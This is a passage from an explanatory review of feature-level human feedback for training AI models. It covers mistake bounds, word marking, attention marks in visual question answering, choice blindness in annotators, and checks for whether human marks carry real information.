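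A mark can also explain a mistake. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that calls a seahorse a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that it is a fish, and that "lives in water" distinguishes it from a horse. The feature is enough for this correction even though it doesn't separate all fish from all mammals.

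The program keeps a list of rules, each made of conditions that must all hold. If a rule caused the mistake, the program adds the condition "does not live in water" to that rule. If no rule applied and the program's default answer was wrong, it starts a new rule with "lives in water". Every mistake adds exactly one condition, so a limit on the number of conditions also limits the number of mistakes.

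Suppose the animals form m groups, and a single feature separates any two groups that have different labels. The program then has at most m rules with at most m conditions each, so it makes at most m² mistakes. If the teacher uses only k different features, the limit is k × m. With 10 groups and 5 features, the limit is 50 mistakes, whether the teacher could choose from 20 features or a million. In one run on 101 animals with 21 features, the program made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly.

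This proof requires a teacher who always gives a valid feature. Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, allows exceptions and proves a limit on mistakes that grows in proportion to the number of exceptions. In earlier robust methods, the limit grew with the square of that number.

All these results are for classification, not reward learning, and they are measured in labels or mistakes rather than in the time people spend marking.

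### Seconds per word and seconds per document

Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, measured how many seconds people take to give feedback. In their system, a person labels a document as relevant or not, then marks the useful words or phrases in a list of up to ten. The program multiplies the counts of the marked words by ten, which makes the classifier rely on them more.

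People took 14.31 seconds on average to label a document and 2.82 seconds to judge a word or phrase. They identified 65 per cent of the 20 most useful words and phrases, while a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents identified 38 per cent. One participant without a background in finance often confused reports about company earnings with reports about takeovers. But she recognised 14 of the 20 most useful words for earnings and wrongly marked five others as useful, and her choices improved the classifier.

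The next table gives the classifiers' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a classifier finds most of the relevant documents and few irrelevant ones. Raghavan and colleagues replayed judgements they had collected earlier so that they could repeat the test many times. For the last row, they used words from written descriptions of the events as the marks.

| Task | 7 documents | 7 documents with marked words | 22 documents |
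|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Ten news events (average) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

With seven documents, marking words helped in every row. But judging ten words adds 28 seconds to each document, so seven documents with marks take up to 298 seconds. In 315 seconds, a person could label 22 documents without marks, which gave a better classifier in the first four tasks. Marking words gave the better classifier for Hurricane Mitch and the other news events, probably because anyone who knows about an event can quickly name its people and places.

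298 seconds is an upper limit because the first documents came without word questions and people can stop marking early. For Hurricane Mitch, marks after the tenth round added little.

### Gains that ordinary tests miss

Modern language models already know a great deal about words, so marks might seem less useful for them. Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, trained such models to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. People had marked the telling passages in 1,200 training reviews. One method trains a network to find the passages a person would mark, and then judges the review from those passages alone. With a model called ELECTRA, the accuracy was:

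| Test data | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews like those in training | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| Amazon product reviews | 72.8% | 84.2% |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | 79.0% | 94.7% |
| Tweets | 67.5% | 66.7% |

The marks made no difference on reviews like those in the training data. They helped on Amazon and Yelp reviews, where words that merely accompany praise in film reviews are no longer reliable clues. Similarly, in the Atari games, gaze helped most after researchers added a misleading symbol to the screen. A researcher who tests only on data like the training data could therefore wrongly conclude that marks are useless.

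Marking every example may also be unnecessary. A second method trains the model to classify each review and find the marked passages at the same time. With this method, ELECTRA scored 84.5 per cent on Yelp with marks on a quarter of the reviews and 84.6 per cent with marks on all of them.

Marks did not help with *language inference*, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. With ELECTRA, the first method lowered the score from 96.0 to 85.4 on familiar sentences and also did worse on unfamiliar ones. Katakkar and colleagues suggest this is because a word that signals agreement in one pair of sentences may signal contradiction in another, whereas words like "amazing" in the film reviews mean much the same everywhere. They also point to the share of the vocabulary that people had marked at least once, which was 80 per cent in the inference data and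 21 per cent in the film reviews.

### Instructions for one choice, descriptions for many

The usefulness of feature-level feedback also depends on how long an agent will act without help. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), a guide helps tourists pick mushrooms by giving either an *instruction*, such as "take the spotted red one", or a *description*, such as "blue is worth −2". A description names both a feature and its value, so it contains more information than an importance mark.

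The *horizon*, H, is the number of choices the tourist will make after hearing the guide. An utterance's average value per choice is

value = (1 / H) × value now + (1 − 1 / H) × average value later

Suppose an instruction is worth 2 points on the current choice and 0.2 on each later one, when the mushroom it names is often missing. A description is worth 1.5 points now and 1 on each later choice. The instruction is better for a single choice, but the description has a higher average per choice over two choices (1.25 points against 1.1) and over four (1.13 against 0.65).

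People behaved roughly as the formula predicts. Ninety-nine participants each advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 utterances. They favoured instructions when the tourist would visit only one patch of mushrooms and descriptions when the tourist would visit more, and 96 participants used both.

Sumers and colleagues then gave these utterances to a program that also learned by trial and error. Over 25 choices, the program scored 12.14 points below perfect choices without advice, 10.23 below when it took the advice literally, and 9.55 below when it also inferred the guide's preferences and the horizon the guide had in mind. For example, it could infer from an instruction that the guide was probably thinking only of the mushrooms in view.

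The setting favoured descriptions because the reward was a weighted sum of a few visible features and participants chose their words from menus. Instructions gain an advantage at short horizons when there are more mushrooms, because a single feature is then less likely to identify the best one. The study did not include ratings or comparisons. It supports using descriptions for an agent that will face many new situations alone, and instructions for one that a person supervises at every step.

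### When plain ratings are the better choice

Ratings suit tasks in which people can judge the result but can't break it down into features. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who simply prefers footballs to basketballs, and a joke or a dance may be another. A rating also requires only one behaviour, so a passenger can rate a taxi ride without taking a second one for comparison.

Human ratings are noisy, but they can be good enough to train agents. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated the behaviour of simulated agents and often gave different ratings to behaviours with nearly the same true return. Agents trained on these ratings still did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings.

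Ratings are also the better choice when people don't know the subject well enough to say what matters. Participants in Raghavan and colleagues' study generally found it very hard to judge words on unfamiliar topics, although the one who struggled with earnings reports still did well. A short trial with both kinds of question would show which kind a group can answer.

Feature-level feedback is unlikely to add much if a developer already has plenty of ratings and the agent will work in the same conditions in which people gave them. It is also unlikely to add much when each judgement is very quick. If someone can rate a clip in 2 seconds and needs 3 more to name a feature, naming features saves time only if it cuts the number of clips by more than 60 per cent.

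## What happens when people mark the wrong things?

Marks save time only if they are correct, and people make four kinds of mistake. Suppose someone reviews a simulated drive in which the car brakes for a pedestrian at a crossing. They label the braking "good" and mark what mattered.

People may mark something irrelevant, such as a billboard. A program that blurs everything unmarked will leave the billboard sharp, so the agent doesn't learn to ignore it. Recorded gaze can contain the same mistake, because a bright billboard draws the eye. This contradicts GABRIL's assumption that gaze doesn't depend on misleading details.

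They may also leave out something relevant, in this case the pedestrian. They may misreport their reasons, for example by naming the pedestrian when they just liked the gentle stop. Finally, a mark can be right in one situation and wrong in another. A traffic light matters at most junctions, but not where a police officer is directing traffic.

None of these mistakes rewards a failure outright, as a misclassified goal state does, but an omission can be just as harmful.

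### An unmarked pedestrian

EXPAND's invariance loss penalises an agent if blurring the unmarked parts of an image changes the agent's Q-values. For example, if nobody marks a pedestrian in a driving scene, the blurred copy looks like a clear road, and the agent is trained to give braking the same value in both images.

In a simplified version, let a be the agent's estimate of how much better braking is than driving on when there is a pedestrian, and b the same estimate for a clear road. The true values are 1 and −1, and one picture in ten shows a pedestrian. With squared errors, the agent minimises

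loss = 0.1 × (a − 1)² + 0.9 × (b + 1)² + 0.1 × λ × (a − b)²

The last term is the invariance loss, with weight λ. The best estimates are:

| λ | a (pedestrian) | b (clear road) | Action at a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | Brakes |
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.89 | Barely prefers to brake |
| 2 | −0.24 | −0.86 | Drives on |
| 10 | −0.65 | −0.82 | Drives on |

With a λ of 2, the agent still acts correctly in nine pictures out of ten, so its average accuracy looks good.

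EXPAND also applies the label "braking was good" to the blurred copies. If the person marked the crossing but not the pedestrian, the agent can learn to brake at empty crossings, in which case the marks have caused causal confusion. With this kind of loss, an unnecessary mark usually does less harm than a missing one, so people who are unsure about an object should mark it.

### Do people know why they chose?

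In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often can't identify what influenced their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

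People also credited things that had no effect. In another study, 152 students read an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the description predicted much the same effect.

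Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements with general theories about what causes what. Such explanations are accurate when the real influence is noticeable and plausible. The clearance between a cup and a laptop is a noticeable and plausible influence, unlike the side of the screen on which a clip appears. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

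In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent by any measure. Their explanations for the swapped photographs were as detailed and confident as those for real choices. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, while others still described the original choice. The researchers called this effect *choice blindness*.

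In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with 50 people who compared chatbot answers. After some choices, the page that asked people to explain their choice showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People failed to report 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. One person praised a rejected answer as "specific and accurate" although it called Lucifer a planet.

However, people may notice a swap without mentioning it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested 64 people on two computer versions of the choice blindness experiment. Afterwards, participants picked out about 65 per cent of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. Their pupils had also widened at unmentioned swaps, a sign of surprise. Many had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. People later identified 83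 per cent of the unmentioned swaps of colour photographs, but only 29 per cent of those of black-and-white faces. Grassi and colleagues caution that the results may not fully apply to card tricks.

A training program would have recorded false reasons either way. In the experiment with colour photographs, ten people never mentioned a swap, and eight of them said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. Ordinary labelling software doesn't swap people's choices, however. These experiments show that people can give convincing reasons for a choice they didn't make, but they don't show how often people's reasons for their real choices are wrong.

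Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. People made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and were paid more for accurate answers, judged that person's weights less accurately than the person did.

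These results are encouraging for feature queries, which also ask about a short list of known features. But the participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and they reported the weights they had used across 100 choices, not the reason for a single choice. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics that Morris and colleagues measured reliably predicted it.

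*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) gives a philosophical reply, arguing that critics of introspection confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, so the stockings study doesn't show that people are ignorant of the process. Even if that is right, it doesn't help a reward model, which has to learn which features caused the choice.

### Which methods rely on explanations?

Basu and colleagues (feature queries), Peng and colleagues (descriptions) and Hwang and colleagues (reasons) all treat a person's explanation of a choice as evidence about the reward. Letting people answer "I don't know" at least allows them to avoid inventing an explanation.

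Goal photographs, feature traces, similarity queries and recorded gaze don't require people to explain their own judgement. When someone marks a sentence as false, another person can check the mark against the source. Boxes like EXPAND's rely on self-knowledge only if people use them to explain their own judgement, and a person can instead mark a pedestrian because pedestrians matter in traffic.

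### Wrong attention maps that worked just as well

In *visual question answering*, a model answers questions about pictures, such as "Is this food sweet?" Models often rely on the wording of the question because some answers are more common than others. The VQA-CP v2 data set exposes this by changing how common the answers are between training and testing. For yes-or-no questions, "no" is more common in training and "yes" in the test.

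In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) examined two methods meant to cure the habit with human marks. Both use gradients to measure how sensitive an answer is to each region of the picture. HINT penalises the model if it ranks the regions differently from a human attention map. Researchers made these maps by having people uncover the parts of a blurred picture that they needed to answer the question. SCR finds the important regions from people's written explanations. It penalises the model if the right answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. It also penalises the model if wrong answers are more sensitive than the right answer to the region that most affects the right answer.

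Shrestha and colleagues trained the same model with correct marks, with the opposite of those marks and with random marks. Without either method, it answered 40.1 per cent of the test questions correctly. With them, it scored:

| Marks used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant regions | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
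| Random regions, redrawn in every round | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the kinds of marks were not statistically significant (p ≥ 0.3). That doesn't rule out a real difference, but each method's scores vary by at most 0.2 points across the kinds of marks, compared with a total gain of 8 to 9 points. Models trained on correct marks and models trained on incorrect marks were also both right or both wrong on about 90 per cent of questions.

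The likely explanation is a *regularising effect*, meaning that the extra loss kept the model from fitting the training data too closely. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0 per cent to 73.9 with HINT and 75.9 with SCR. The model gave the answer "no" less often, which helped in a test where "yes" was more common. With HINT, accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 41.1 to 65.2 per cent, but on counting questions only from 12.0 to 13.8. On a data set with similar answer frequencies in training and testing, both methods reduced accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 per cent.

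To test the explanation, the researchers replaced the marks with a deliberately crude penalty:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss for giving any answer a score above zero

This penalises right and wrong answers alike. It raised test accuracy to 48.9 per cent without any marks when applied to a fixed 1 per cent of the training data.

The correct marks did have some effect on which regions influenced the model's answers. For 30 per cent of HINT's correct answers and 20 per cent of SCR's, the most influential region was among the three most relevant. Both figures were higher than with incorrect marks, but accuracy was no better.

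### Later evidence that marks can help

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, showed that a different method can benefit from the content of marks. VisFIS trains a model to answer correctly from the marked objects alone and to be unsure when it sees only unmarked ones. It also penalises reliance on unmarked objects and encourages the model to give objects the same importance as the marks do. In tests with changed answer frequencies, the accuracy was:

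| Data set | Best result without marks | HINT | VisFIS | VisFIS with random marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | 39.1% | 38.0% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| GQA | 31.8% | 32.0% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
| VQA-HAT | 29.3% | 27.4% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

The result for HINT supports Shrestha and colleagues' criticism, but VisFIS clearly needed correct marks. The gap between real and random marks is larger than the benefit of marking, because VisFIS hides unmarked objects during training, so random marks often remove what the model needs. On CLEVR-XAI, real marks beat random ones by 10.5 points but beat the best training without marks by only 4.7. The marks for CLEVR-XAI and GQA came from existing descriptions of what the pictures contain. Only VQA-HAT used people's attention maps, and the gain there was 1.9 points.

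A correct mark can also become wrong inside the system. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) studied models that receive a list of detected objects instead of the picture. The list contained all the relevant information for only 30 per cent of the training questions. Programs usually match marks to detected objects by location. This method selected 5.4 objects per question on average, but only 2.6 had the right content.

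Reich and Schultz then added the missing information to the training data and matched marks by content as well as location. They tested the models on questions with complete information but changed answer frequencies. VisFIS's advantage over the same model without marks rose from 1.7 to 6.3 points, and HINT went from slightly hurting performance to improving it by 1.6 points. This fix requires a full description of every picture, which most systems don't have.

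In *GazeAct*, recorded gaze helped the robots while uninformative attention targets made them perform worse, so a general regularising effect would not explain those results either.

### Disagreement and noise

People may also mark different things because they want different things. Suppose instead that every user of the coffee robot cares about clearance, but each names the wrong feature one time in five. Asking more people reduces this noise. A majority vote is right 90 per cent of the time with three people and 99 per cent of the time with eleven.

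Suppose that 60 per cent of users care only about clearance, 40 per cent care only about smoothness, and nobody makes mistakes. Polling more users will make the vote favour clearance more reliably, but the robot will still be wrong for 40 per cent of them. Averaging gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which match no user's preferences. A researcher can tell real differences from random mistakes by asking the same people again, since the differences will mostly persist while the mistakes will change.

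Such differences may be common. Wu cites research on chatbot comparisons in which preferences diverged for systematic reasons in over 30 per cent of examples. Wu also trained reward models on a set of comparisons after reversing 30 per cent of the labels. Most of the reward signal survived when the reversed labels were on the clearest pairs, but it almost disappeared when they were on the closest pairs. The harm therefore depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many.

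Averaging marks on a picture also hides why people differ. In Liang and colleagues' heatmaps, a spot clicked by one of three people gets a third of the full strength, whether the other two disagreed or overlooked it. For an invariance loss, it may be better to keep every object that anyone marked. If each of three people has a 70 per cent chance of marking the pedestrian and a 10 per cent chance of marking the billboard, a majority vote keeps the pedestrian 78 per cent of the time and the billboard 3 per cent. Keeping every mark raises these figures to 97 and 27 per cent, which is better if missing the pedestrian is much worse than keeping the billboard.

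### Checking whether marks carry information

A reader can look for four checks in a study, or run them on a system:

| Check | Result if the marks carry real information |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the marks between pictures | Real marks beat both shuffled marks and no marks |
| Train on an equal number of unmarked labels | The agent trained with marks does better |
| Change a feature that people called irrelevant | The agent's decision stays the same |
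| Test in changed surroundings | The advantage of marks remains or grows |

Shuffling the marks keeps their number, size and usual positions, so it is a stricter control than drawing regions at random. If real and shuffled marks give the same improvement, the cause is probably regularisation. If training with real marks works better than training with shuffled marks but no better than training with none, the shuffled marks did harm and the real ones didn't help.

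Comparing results at an equal number of labels isolates the effect of the marks. If the marks are worth collecting, training with them should also give better results when both groups of annotators get the same total time.

For the third check, a tester might replace the billboard or change its colour. The tester should also remove the pedestrian, because an agent that ignores everything would pass the billboard test. Someone other than the original annotator should decide which changes ought to affect the agent's behaviour. If the test relies on the original marks and they left out the pedestrian, an agent that has learned to ignore pedestrians will pass.

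A model that passes this check in familiar surroundings still needs to be tested in new ones. Ying and colleagues measured how well models ignored unmarked objects, along with two similar qualities. Adding these measurements to ordinary accuracy did not improve predictions of how well models would do when answer frequencies changed (the correlation was 0.85 with them and 0.86 without).

Testing in changed surroundings can also mislead. The models Shrestha and colleagues trained on random marks did well on VQA-CP v2 because the test penalised one particular habit, which almost any disturbance weakened. A test of agents should therefore include some trained on shuffled marks, and should change more than one thing, such as the objects, the lighting and how often each answer is right. Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy on the training data, which shouldn't fall sharply if a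 model has learned to use the right part of the picture.
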